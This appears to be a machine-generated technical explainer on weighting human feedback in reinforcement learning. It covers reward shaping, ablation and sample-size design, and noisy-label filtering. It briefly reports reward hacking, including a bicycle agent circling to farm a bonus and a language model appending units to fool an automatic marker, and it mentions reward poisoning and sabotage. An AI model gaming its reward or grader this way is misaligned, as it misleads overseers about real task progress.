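# Weighting Human Feedback by Its Effect on Performance in Reinforcement Learning

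## Human feedback as part of the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, chooses an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually weighted as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return.

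*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example. The state is the picture on the screen, the actions are the character's possible moves, and the reward is the game score. This score is the *task reward*, the reward that defines success. It is very sparse in this game, so an agent that starts out acting at random can play for a long time without scoring, and until it scores it has almost nothing to learn from.

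People can fill some of that gap. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who cannot perform as well as the athlete but can still help the athlete improve. Someone who can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the task may still be able to judge an attempt at it. Where a task reward already exists, such judgements can shorten training. But they vary in quality, and a standard learning algorithm treats a number from a person exactly like one from the game.

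### Forms of guidance and how they become numbers

Approval and disapproval are the easiest kinds of feedback to convert into reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists systems in which the trainer gives any value between −1 and 1, only +1 or −1, or a word such as "Bravo!". Trainers have sent these signals through buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of brain activity.

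Advice on actions is a suggestion of what the agent should do next. A program turns this advice into a reward by giving the agent a positive amount whenever it takes the proposed action. People usually give written instructions before training starts, often as if-then rules. In one system in Najar and Chetouani's survey, each rule that applied in the current state raised or lowered the estimated value of an action by a constant, depending on whether the rule was for or against that action.

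In a preference judgement, a person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. This choice contains no number, so the designer fits a *reward model*, a network that learns from many such choices to predict the reward people would give. The model can then score behaviour that nobody has judged. Hand-written scoring rules need no conversion because they are already formulas, which might add points for each metre of progress and subtract them for a collision.

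These conversions can distort what the person meant. A trainer who approves of an action has often already considered its consequences, whereas a reward is meant to be added to the rewards that follow. Najar and Chetouani report that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone tested several discount factors in their model of trainers' approval and found that zero, which ignores future feedback, worked best. Under this interpretation, approval evaluates a single action, so an agent that sums it over an episode misinterprets it.

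### The additive form

The most direct way to use human feedback is to add it to the task reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w₁F₁(s, a) + w₂F₂(s, a) + … + wₙFₙ(s, a)

Here R is the task reward for action a in state s, each F is one feedback component (such as one trainer's approvals or one scoring rule), and each w is that component's weight. The agent trains on R′. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that the designer still judges the result by R alone. A component is therefore worth including only if training on R′ produces a policy that collects more task reward, or collects it sooner.

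The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the feedback it multiplies. If a game gives 100 points for winning and a trainer presses a one-point approval button 200 times in an episode, a weight of 1 makes the approvals count for twice as much as the win.

Designers can also use human feedback without adding it to the reward. Najar and Chetouani describe systems that feed advice into the agent's value estimates, its policy or individual decisions, and Bahrpeyma distinguishes additive rewards from schemes in which a learned reward replaces R. With a replacement, the designer may have no separate task reward to check the human signal against.

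### Noise, unhelpfulness and sabotage

Human feedback can be bad in different ways, which call for different remedies. Noisy feedback often differs from what the same person would say on reflection, because the trainer makes a mistake, reacts late or stops paying attention. If the errors are random, collecting more judgements helps because the errors tend to cancel out.

Unhelpful feedback lowers task performance when the agent follows it, no matter how consistently the trainer gives it. Najar and Chetouani describe how this can happen even when trainers are careful. Trainers who can only give approval also use it to guide the agent's next action, but the learning algorithm credits it to the action the agent has just taken. This impairs learning, which improves significantly once trainers have a separate channel for guidance. Collecting more of the misdirected approval would only reinforce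 what the agent has wrongly learned, and checking the trainer's consistency would not reveal the problem.

There is a mathematical reason to expect even sensible-looking signals to be unhelpful. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Unless two reward functions rank all policies identically, they can meet this condition over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do always exist when the agent chooses among deterministic policies or a finite set of stochastic ones. The paper shows that improving the substitute reward can reduce the true return, but how often this happens with a given trainer's feedback has to be measured.

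Sabotage is feedback that someone falsifies to push the agent towards bad behaviour. Research on *reward poisoning attacks* studies an adversary who alters rewards and has to account for the size of each change. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) uses the same accounting for a benign purpose, changing rewards as little as possible so that the agent performs well while avoiding forbidden actions. Sabotage can look just like honest bad advice in a log of feedback, but a saboteur can adapt, for instance by giving good feedback until the system relies on it, so a defence that works against stable errors may fail against sabotage.

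### Naive shaping and the bicycle

Naive shaping adds a feedback component to the reward at a fixed weight, whatever the feedback's quality. The standard cautionary example is Randløv and Alstrøm's (1998) *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which a simulated agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, a consistent, noise-free, hand-written rule rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reproduces the passage reporting that the agent kept circling its starting point in loops 20 to 50 metres in radius. The agent collected the bonus during the part of each lap when it was heading towards the goal.

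In Klassen's example, four positions stand in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Under the task reward, the best policy is to go straight to the goal, for a return of 97 from the first position. With a bonus of 3 points for each forward move between positions, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. Another round trip always increases the return, so the agent never has a reason to finish.

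The harm from the bonus depends on its weight, w. A trip back and forth earns 3w − 2, which is negative when w is below two thirds. At a weight of 0.5, the bonus still encourages forward movement and the best policy still reaches the goal, but at 0.7, the reward for going back and forth is positive and the best policy never reaches the goal. A designer who tested only 0.5 would not see this problem.

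### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the extra reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the agent the discounted change in that score as it moves from s to the next state s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

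In Klassen's example, the four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also gets 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3, so a trip back and forth loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. Every route from the first position to the goal, including those that double back, collects the same 9 extra points.

The general argument is similar. When the discounted bonuses along a path are added together, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Under the usual conditions on how episodes end, only −Φ(s) remains, where s is the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount, which preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between them. The bonus avoids the problem in the bicycle example because its total return is the same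 for every policy, which is the exception that the theorem on unhackable rewards allows.

Multiplying a potential-based reward by a fixed weight w preserves this guarantee, because the result is also potential-based, with potential wΦ. The guarantee requires no knowledge of how actions lead to new states. According to Bahrpeyma, other safe forms need further assumptions about the task or a larger description of the state. The classical result assumes that Φ stays fixed, so potentials that change during training need a modified formula.

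The guarantee does not extend to learning speed. Bahrpeyma notes that much less is known in theory about when shaping makes a task easier to learn than about when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose initial value estimates come from the potential. The potential thus acts as a first guess about how good each state is, which helps explain why it matters so much in practice. Klassen points out that the ideal guess is the true optimal value of each state, and approximates this value in a grid world where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 as minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. A bad guess slows learning because the agent has to unlearn it, and if training ends too early,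 the agent can be left with a worse policy than it would have reached without shaping.

A trainer's approval usually attaches to an action, while a potential attaches to a state, so a designer cannot simply treat human feedback as potential-based. Adding raw approvals to the task reward is still naive shaping, and its safety depends on the weight they are given. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that even with hand-written rewards for a humanoid robot, naive formulations can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants and need careful tuning.

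### Fixed and decaying weights

The simplest weighting rule is to choose a number before training and leave it alone. The next simplest lowers the weight as training proceeds. Knox and Stone did this with TAMER, their framework for learning from a trainer's approval. TAMER fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state. When they combined it with a task reward, one of the eight methods they proposed was, in Najar and Chetouani's notation,

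R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β · Ĥ(s, a)

where β is a weight that decays. The case for decay is that guidance is worth most while the agent knows little. As β approaches zero the agent trains on something close to the task reward alone, which gives it a chance to correct whatever the trainer got wrong. Good guidance fades on the same timetable.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) directly compares fixed weights on human feedback taken from brain signals. When a person sees a robot make a mistake, the brain produces a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. A network uses the recording to estimate the probability p that the person perceived an error, and the agent receives 1 − p as its human reward. The agent had to make a simulated robot arm pick up a can and set it down at a goal without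 hitting nearby objects. The brain signals came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so nobody reacted live to the simulated arm during training.

In the last third of training, agents with this feedback succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. Agents with only the sparse task reward never succeeded, and agents with a dense, hand-engineered reward succeeded in 54 per cent. Kim and colleagues call the 39 and 54 per cent results comparable, though the spread across runs was nearly as large as the averages. They then varied the weight on the human signal. At 0.1, their default, agents improved only gradually. At 0.4, the gains were moderate and less consistent. Learning was fastest and the final return highest at 0.7.

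The results do not justify recommending a weight of 0.7. It was the largest of three values tested on one task, so the best weight may be higher. The return in these comparisons also rewarded staying near a predefined expert path, so it measured more than task success. Kim and colleagues say the best value may depend on task difficulty and on the reliability of the decoder, whose accuracy was between 70 and 90 per cent for most participants.

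Suppose a trainer sends +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, and is right with probability q. A good action then receives 2q − 1 on average, which is 0.8 if the trainer is right 90 per cent of the time, 0.4 at 70 per cent and 0 at 50 per cent. The standard deviation rises from 0.6 to 0.92 and then to 1. To establish with equal confidence that an action is good, an agent needs roughly nine times as many judgements from the 70 per cent trainer as from the 90 per cent one. A higher weight doesn't make the feedback more reliable, because it multiplies the average and the standard deviation alike. It only increases the feedback's influence relative to the task reward, which helps when the trainer is reliable but mostly adds noise when the trainer is close to guessing. A single fixed weight for people of differing reliability will therefore be too low for some and too high for others.

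Kim and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving human feedback a low weight at first so that the agent explores, then raising the weight to emphasise human preferences. This is the reverse of TAMER, where the weight β decays. Both schedules have a plausible rationale, but they depend only on time, so a careless trainer gains or loses influence at the same rate as a careful one. Some of the methods in Bahrpeyma's review instead adjust the weights according to measured task performance.

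## Measuring whether a feedback component helps

Adjusting weights by measured performance requires a definition of performance and a way to attribute a change in it to one feedback component. It also takes a lot of data, because the difference in performance between two training runs with identical settings can be larger than the effect of the feedback.

### What counts as performance

The agent's training reward R′ cannot show whether a feedback component helps, because R′ includes the feedback. Doubling the weight on a trainer's approvals raises R′ even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a language model learning to answer questions with a search tool. The model's training reward stayed at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

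The usual alternative is the return on the task reward alone. Where a task has a clear finish, a success rate is easier to interpret. The designer freezes the policy, runs it in separate evaluation episodes without feedback and counts the successes. The designer can also measure speed of learning, either as the number of steps the agent needs to reach a set score or as the area under its learning curve. If nobody trusts the task reward, the designer can check agreement with a small set of careful human judgements.

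A component can improve one of these measures, such as learning speed, while worsening another, such as final performance. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, trained an agent to play the Atari game Breakout with help from a teacher, a program whose own training they had stopped early. With a fixed penalty for departing from the teacher's choices, the agent learned very quickly at first but levelled off well below an agent trained on the game score alone.

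When feedback speeds up early learning but lowers final performance, the agent with the larger area under the curve depends on when training stops. Suppose an agent with feedback climbs steadily to 60 per cent success in 1 million steps and stays there, while an agent without it climbs steadily to 80 per cent over 4 million steps and stays there. Over the first 4 million steps, the agent with feedback averages 52.5 per cent success and the other averages 40. Over 10 million steps, the averages are 57 and 64 per cent. Designers should therefore choose the measure and the length of training before they see any results.

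Researchers should also avoid mixing final and best scores in a comparison. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that one Atari method had looked better than a rival because its evaluation used maximum scores. When they evaluated the rival the same way, it scored far higher.

Separate evaluation also has weaknesses. In one experiment in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a model learned to append the units that an automatic marker required. This produced an apparent gain of 99 per cent without any real improvement. Reading a sample of the answers would expose that trick, but a score cannot measure what its designer left out, such as a trainer's objection to a dangerous shortcut.

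### Training with and without the component

The most direct test is to train the agent with and without the component and compare the resulting policies. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) train simulated robots in three versions, or *arms*: task reward only, hand-written rules only, and a mixture of both. A designer can measure what the rules add by comparing the mixture with the task-only arm, and what the task reward adds by comparing it with the rules-only arm. Lee and colleagues give the example of a bonus for walking like a person, which might prevent a humanoid robot from discovering faster gaits. A designer who made only the second comparison could miss that harm, because both arms contain the bonus.

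A test result applies only to the feedback weight used in that test. In the four-position example, the forward bonus did no harm at a weight of 0.5 but ruined performance at 0.7. The learning rate can also distort the comparison. As Du and colleagues point out, an extra signal that points in exactly the same direction as the main one has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so the learning rate of the agent without feedback should be tuned separately.

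Each arm requires at least one full training run, and usually many. Shorter runs save money, but they favour components that speed up early learning, and Bahrpeyma warns that they can be sensitive to random variation. Checking first whether the component affects learning at all takes less compute, and a component that barely does hardly needs a with-and-without test. For example, *What Outcome RL Buys* found that a milestone reward from a competing method was zero 96.7 per cent of the time. The reward supplied 4.7 per cent of the total advantage, the signal of how much better or worse an attempt did than expected, and never changed that signal's sign.

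With several components, the designer can leave out one at a time. Ten components then need 11 arms, whereas testing every combination would need 1,024. The cheaper design can mislead when components interact, as these invented success rates show:

| Components in use | A and B need each other | A and B duplicate each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 40% | 60% |
| B only | 40% | 60% |
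| Both | 60% | 60% |

The middle column might describe a game in which one trainer approves of picking up a key, another approves of carrying it to a door, and only opening the door scores. Each component would appear useless if tested alone. If each were left out in turn, each would appear to add 20 points, although the pair adds only 20 in total. In the right-hand column, leaving out either component does not lower the score, so a designer might discard both and lose 20 points. Removing one component and then retesting the rest avoids that mistake. With two components, it is practical to run all four arms (neither, each alone, and both) and measure these effects directly.

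### Comparing policy gradients

A cheaper method looks inside a single training run. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest. The designer computes one gradient from the task reward, g_R, and another from the component, g_F, then takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g_R, g_F) = (g_R · g_F) / (‖g_R‖ ‖g_F‖)

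If the agent takes a small step of size α along g_R + w·g_F, the expected task return changes by approximately α(‖g_R‖² + w·g_R · g_F). The feedback component contributes the second term, which has the same sign as the cosine between g_R and g_F. A cosine near zero means the component has almost no immediate effect on the task. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) adds that a cosine of 1 is not ideal either, because the extra signal then adds no new information.

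Du and colleagues illustrate how agreement can change with one parameter, θ. The main task is to minimise (θ − 10)², and the extra signal minimises θ². At θ = −20, raising θ reduces both quantities, so the cosine between their gradients is 1. At θ = 5, raising θ still reduces (θ − 10)² but increases θ², so the cosine is −1 and the extra signal, which helped at first, now hinders the main task.

Their rule follows the extra gradient only while the cosine is not negative. They tested it in 1,000 pairs of grid worlds, where a teacher had learned to collect rewards of 5 and 10 points and the student then faced the same layout without the 10-point rewards. After 10,000 steps, students using the cosine rule averaged 3 points. Students using only the task reward scored slightly above 1, those copying the teacher scored 0, and those adding the two signals scored 1.

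The rule did worse than simple addition when the teacher was perfect, because noisy gradients sometimes made good advice look bad. In an image-classification test, the rule took about 15,000 steps to shut out an unhelpful signal. Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, their rule still converges to a local optimum of the main task, but not that it converges faster.

The method's limitations matter particularly for human feedback. An agent that has never scored in Montezuma's Revenge has no task gradient to compare with, although this is when it most needs help. A potential-based reward changes every policy's value by the same amount, so its expected gradient is zero and its measured cosine is noise, even if it greatly speeds up learning. Since g_R · (g_A + g_B) equals g_R · g_A + g_R · g_B, two components that each score zero also score zero together, even if the combination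 would lead the agent to its first reward. A negative cosine is evidence only about the current step, because a step that lowers performance now can lead to better learning later.

### How many episodes and how many runs

Suppose a policy trained with feedback succeeds 65 per cent of the time and one trained without it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The number of evaluation episodes needed for each policy is approximately

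n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the policies are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 episodes per arm. Telling 65 from 55 per cent takes only about 370. With 100 episodes each, the worse of the 65 and 60 per cent policies would come out ahead about a fifth of the time.

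In an example from Verma, one version of the search model scored 66.7 per cent on a set of about 36 trivia questions and 55.6 per cent on a set of 500. With 36 questions, the margin of error is about 16 points either way. Testing both policies on the same questions or starting positions, and analysing the results in pairs, usually reduces the noise.

But running 1,470 episodes per arm compares only two particular policies. The designer wants to know whether training with the feedback tends to produce better policies, and training is itself random. Its random choices, such as the network's starting values and the agent's exploratory moves, are initialised by a number called a *seed*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten training runs on a simulated running task, which differed only in their seeds, into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed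 significantly (p = 0.0016), although the groups differed only by chance.

If the true success rates of separate runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of at least 7 points, no matter how many episodes are used to evaluate them. Verma calculates that, with this spread, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Uncertainty from evaluation increases these numbers. When comparing success rates of 65 and 60 per cent, the requirement rises from 16 runs per arm to about 30 with 100 evaluation episodes per run, but only to about 17 with 1,000. Extra evaluation is therefore worthwhile when training is expensive, but it cannot replace repeated training.

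Results for large language models also vary with the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that three fine-tuning runs of one 35-billion-parameter model, differing only in seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than the effect of any change to data or method in the study.

Seeds are also only one source of variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) found that, for agents that operate computers, the seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance. Most of the variance came from the batch of training data or was explained by neither. For human feedback, this suggests collecting fresh judgements for some of the runs, because twenty runs on one afternoon's approvals show whether those approvals helped, but not whether the same trainer would help again.

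Testing many components also raises the risk of a false positive. If ten components have no effect and the designer tests each independently at the 5 per cent level, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will appear to help or harm.

### Summarising runs that vary widely

These calculations work best when results cluster around an average, but reinforcement learning results often don't. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In about 68 per cent of cases, a statistical test rejected a bell-shaped distribution. On one pendulum task, about 30 per cent of one algorithm's runs failed while the others learned. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that departures from a bell-shaped distribution can make a test's stated error rates inaccurate.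 The numbers of runs given above are therefore rough guides.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the middle half. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and needs far fewer runs than the median. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, they found that comparing medians reliably took 50 to 100 runs per game.

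The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run with the component beats a random run without it on the same task, averaged over tasks. A value of 50 per cent means no advantage either way. The probability doesn't measure how large the advantage is, so it should be reported with a measure of size.

Suppose eight runs without feedback score 0, 10, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70. Their mean is 50 and their interquartile mean is 63. If feedback turns the two failures into scores of 63 and changes nothing else, the mean rises by 14.5 points but the interquartile mean rises by only 1. The probability of improvement is 59 per cent, counting ties as half. Preventing failures may be the component's only benefit, and the interquartile mean would barely reflect it. A confidence interval would not show this benefit either, because it describes uncertainty about the average and narrows with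 more runs, even if their scores vary widely. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which shows the spread.

### Without a trusted task reward

When no task reward is reliable enough to serve as the standard, human judgements of whole episodes can take its place. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of episodes matches a person's:

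σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that drives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes the other 10 per cent has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings match on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

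The same calculation can test a component without training. Suppose a designer adds a rule that subtracts another 50 points for a crash. At a weight of 1, the risky policy's expected return falls to −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. At a weight of 0.5, it returns 1.5, so the ranking doesn't change. The rule corrects the ranking only at weights above 0.8.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. When participants saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the task's performance measure, so the study did not test the coefficient on rankings from real experts, who make errors and disagree.

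The number of judgements also matters. In the grid world, coefficients from 12 episodes correlated closely with those from 1,200, but a full ranking of 12 episodes gives 66 pairs to compare. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a racing game the coefficient predicted success reliably only above a certain number of preferences. Its main experiments collected at most 40, probably too few for the coefficient to help. The variety of episodes matters too. If the recorded bicycle rides had included no circling, the bonus for heading towards the goal could have looked perfect.

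A high coefficient doesn't show that a component makes learning easier. Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged when the episodes being compared have the same starting conditions, so useful and useless potentials get the same coefficient. The designer still has to train agents and have people judge the results.

Those judgements should be separate from the ones that trained the reward model, since a model can fit its training labels and still fail on new behaviour. They should also be updated as the policy improves, because it starts to behave in ways the original judges never saw. Ratings can be more useful here than preferences. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that someone who compares two bad attempts can call them equal but cannot say that both are bad.

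## Finding and correcting wrong labels

When some of a trainer's labels are wrong, the designer can lower the weight of the whole feedback component, but this also weakens the correct labels. If the designer can find the wrong labels or estimate how often they occur, the component can keep more of its influence.

### How errors weaken the signal

If a trainer gets a fraction e of the +1 and −1 labels wrong, the average signal is 1 − 2e times its full size, as calculated earlier. At 30 per cent error this is 0.4, and above 50 per cent the average signal has the wrong sign.

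Wrong labels make the difference between two actions look smaller, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows faster than the difference shrinks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 55 per cent of attempts after one opening move and 45 per cent after another. With perfect labels and the same error limits as in the earlier sample-size formula, the designer needs about 390 attempts per move to detect the difference. If the trainer gets 30 per cent of the labels wrong, the apparent success rates become 52 and 48 per cent, and the designer needs about 2,450 attempts per move, roughly six times as many. For an error rate e, the multiplier is approximately 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at 10 per cent error and 25 at 40 per cent. This assumes that outcomes vary a lot even with perfect labels. If the agent is learning about one action that is always good, the trainer's errors are the only noise and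 reliability matters even more, which is why the earlier comparison of 70 and 90 per cent trainers gave a ninefold difference.

*CANDERE-COACH* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy approval and disapproval, argues that an agent with unlimited feedback and training time will learn the correct policy as long as right labels outnumber wrong ones. In its experiments, noise harmed learning most when feedback was limited.

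Trainers rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. A *false positive* is approval of a failure, and a *false negative* is disapproval of a success. If labels are 1 and 0, and FP and FN are the rates of these errors, a success receives 1 − FN on average and a failure receives FP. The gap between them is

J = 1 − FN − FP

J is Youden's index, which equals 1 − 2e when both error rates are e. J can be zero even if most labels are right. For example, if an agent fails 90 per cent of the time, a trainer who disapproves of everything is right 90 per cent of the time, but the labels contain no information about which attempts succeeded.

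Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a threshold for learning from this index. They analysed a common way of training language models, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and a checker marks each answer 1 or 0. The algorithm then standardises the marks by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, their simplified model gives its rate of change as

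dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect.

To test this, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems, while a program flipped the results of the automatic tests at chosen rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After training, the averages over five runs were:

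| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results fit the threshold well. Rad and colleagues also predict that noise with a positive J only slows learning. At J = 0.5, the model would need about twice as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. They stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that those runs would eventually have reached the same accuracy. Their estimate is lower than the fourfold increase in labels given by the sample-size formula because their equation describes the average movement and omits random variation.

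At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say their theory supports this result, but the decay rates they cite imply the opposite. Late in training, the share of wrong answers should fall as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them. Their equation fits the result earlier in training. When 13 per cent of answers are right, a 70 per cent false-positive rate makes σ more than twice as large as a 70 per cent false-negative rate does, so the model learns less than half as fast with the false positives. Once the model is right more than half the time, false negatives slow learning more. With this kind of algorithm, a strict trainer may therefore work better than a generous one early in training.

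### Filtering out implausible labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which reversing only 10 per cent of preference labels dramatically lowered performance, although the sample-size formula implies that relatively few extra labels should make up for that much error. A reward model with few labels can memorise the wrong ones instead of averaging them out, which probably explains the drop. But networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that contradicts a partly trained model is more likely than others to be wrong.

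RIME is a method for learning from preference judgements that uses this tendency to filter labels. The reward model scores two stretches of behaviour and converts the difference into a probability that a person would prefer each one. The mismatch between a label and this prediction is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. The mismatch is 0.11 if P is 90 per cent and 4.6 if P is 1 per cent. At each update of the reward model, RIME sorts the labels by their mismatch:

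1. It trains on labels below a lower threshold as they stand.
2. It reverses labels above 6.9, where the model gave the person's choice less than one chance in 1,000, and trains on the reversed versions.
3. It leaves out everything in between.

The lower threshold is −ln ρ + αρ + βs, where ρ is the largest mismatch among the labels that RIME trusted at the last update, α is 0.5 and s is the standard deviation of the mismatches. The first two terms come from a lower bound on the mismatch of wrong labels. If the mismatch on right labels never exceeds a small number ρ, the model gives the wrong option a probability of at most about ρ, so a wrong label has a mismatch of at least about −ln ρ.

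The term βs adds tolerance because the agent's behaviour keeps changing and the model's predictions are less reliable on behaviour it has not seen. During training, β falls from 3 to 1. If ρ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 3.85 to 2.85. RIME would at first accept any choice to which the model assigned a probability above about 2 per cent, and later only those above about 6 per cent.

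This argument depends on the reward model already predicting correct labels well, which it doesn't do at the start. RIME therefore gives the reward model a *warm start*. Before anyone gives a preference, the agent explores, with a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The reward model learns to predict this bonus, so it begins with some information about the agent's surroundings. The policy's performance also drops less when training switches from exploration to preferences.

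Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on. A program supplied the labels by choosing the stretch of behaviour with the higher true reward, then reversing a set share of its choices. The first three columns of results use the same number of labels for each task (500, 2,000 and 10,000 respectively).

| Simulated task | RIME, 10% wrong | RIME, 20% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong, twice the labels | PEBBLE, 30% wrong, twice the labels |
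|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (return) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
| Four-legged walking (return) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Button pressing (success) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% | 22.0% |

RIME performed well when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, but at 30 per cent it needed more labels to do so. In the paper's main comparisons, every method gets more labels at higher error rates, so the results understate how much wrong labels harm performance. RIME did no better than PEBBLE on a running task, where their returns averaged 602 and 605 respectively across the error rates.

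The filter and the warm start depend on each other to different degrees. In two-legged walking with 30 per cent error, the filter alone scored 457 and the warm start alone 483, compared with 741 for the two together. In button pressing, the filter alone reached 64.7 per cent and the warm start alone 25.8. A simpler filter, which gradually raised the share of high-mismatch labels it discarded to 30 per cent, came close to RIME on button pressing and four-legged walking. That limit equalled the true error rate, which a designer would not normally know. Results varied widely across the five runs of each method, so the ranking of the two filters is uncertain.

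In one experiment, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels comparing a simulated one-legged robot's attempts at backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their choices disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward function, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If those disagreements had been random errors, the signal would have been a fifth of its full strength, and 100 labels would probably have been far too few. The students may have disagreed with the expert mainly on close comparisons, where a mistake does little harm, or the expert's reward function may have missed some of what makes a good backflip.

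### Correcting for known error rates

A designer who knows how often a trainer makes each kind of mistake can correct the reward without identifying any wrong label. A failure receives FP on average, and a success receives FP + J. Subtracting FP and dividing by J gives a reward that averages 0 for a failure and 1 for a success:

corrected reward = (observed label − FP) / J

Suppose a trainer approves of 90 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, so J is 0.7. An approval becomes 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a disapproval becomes −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. A success then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1, and a failure averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0.

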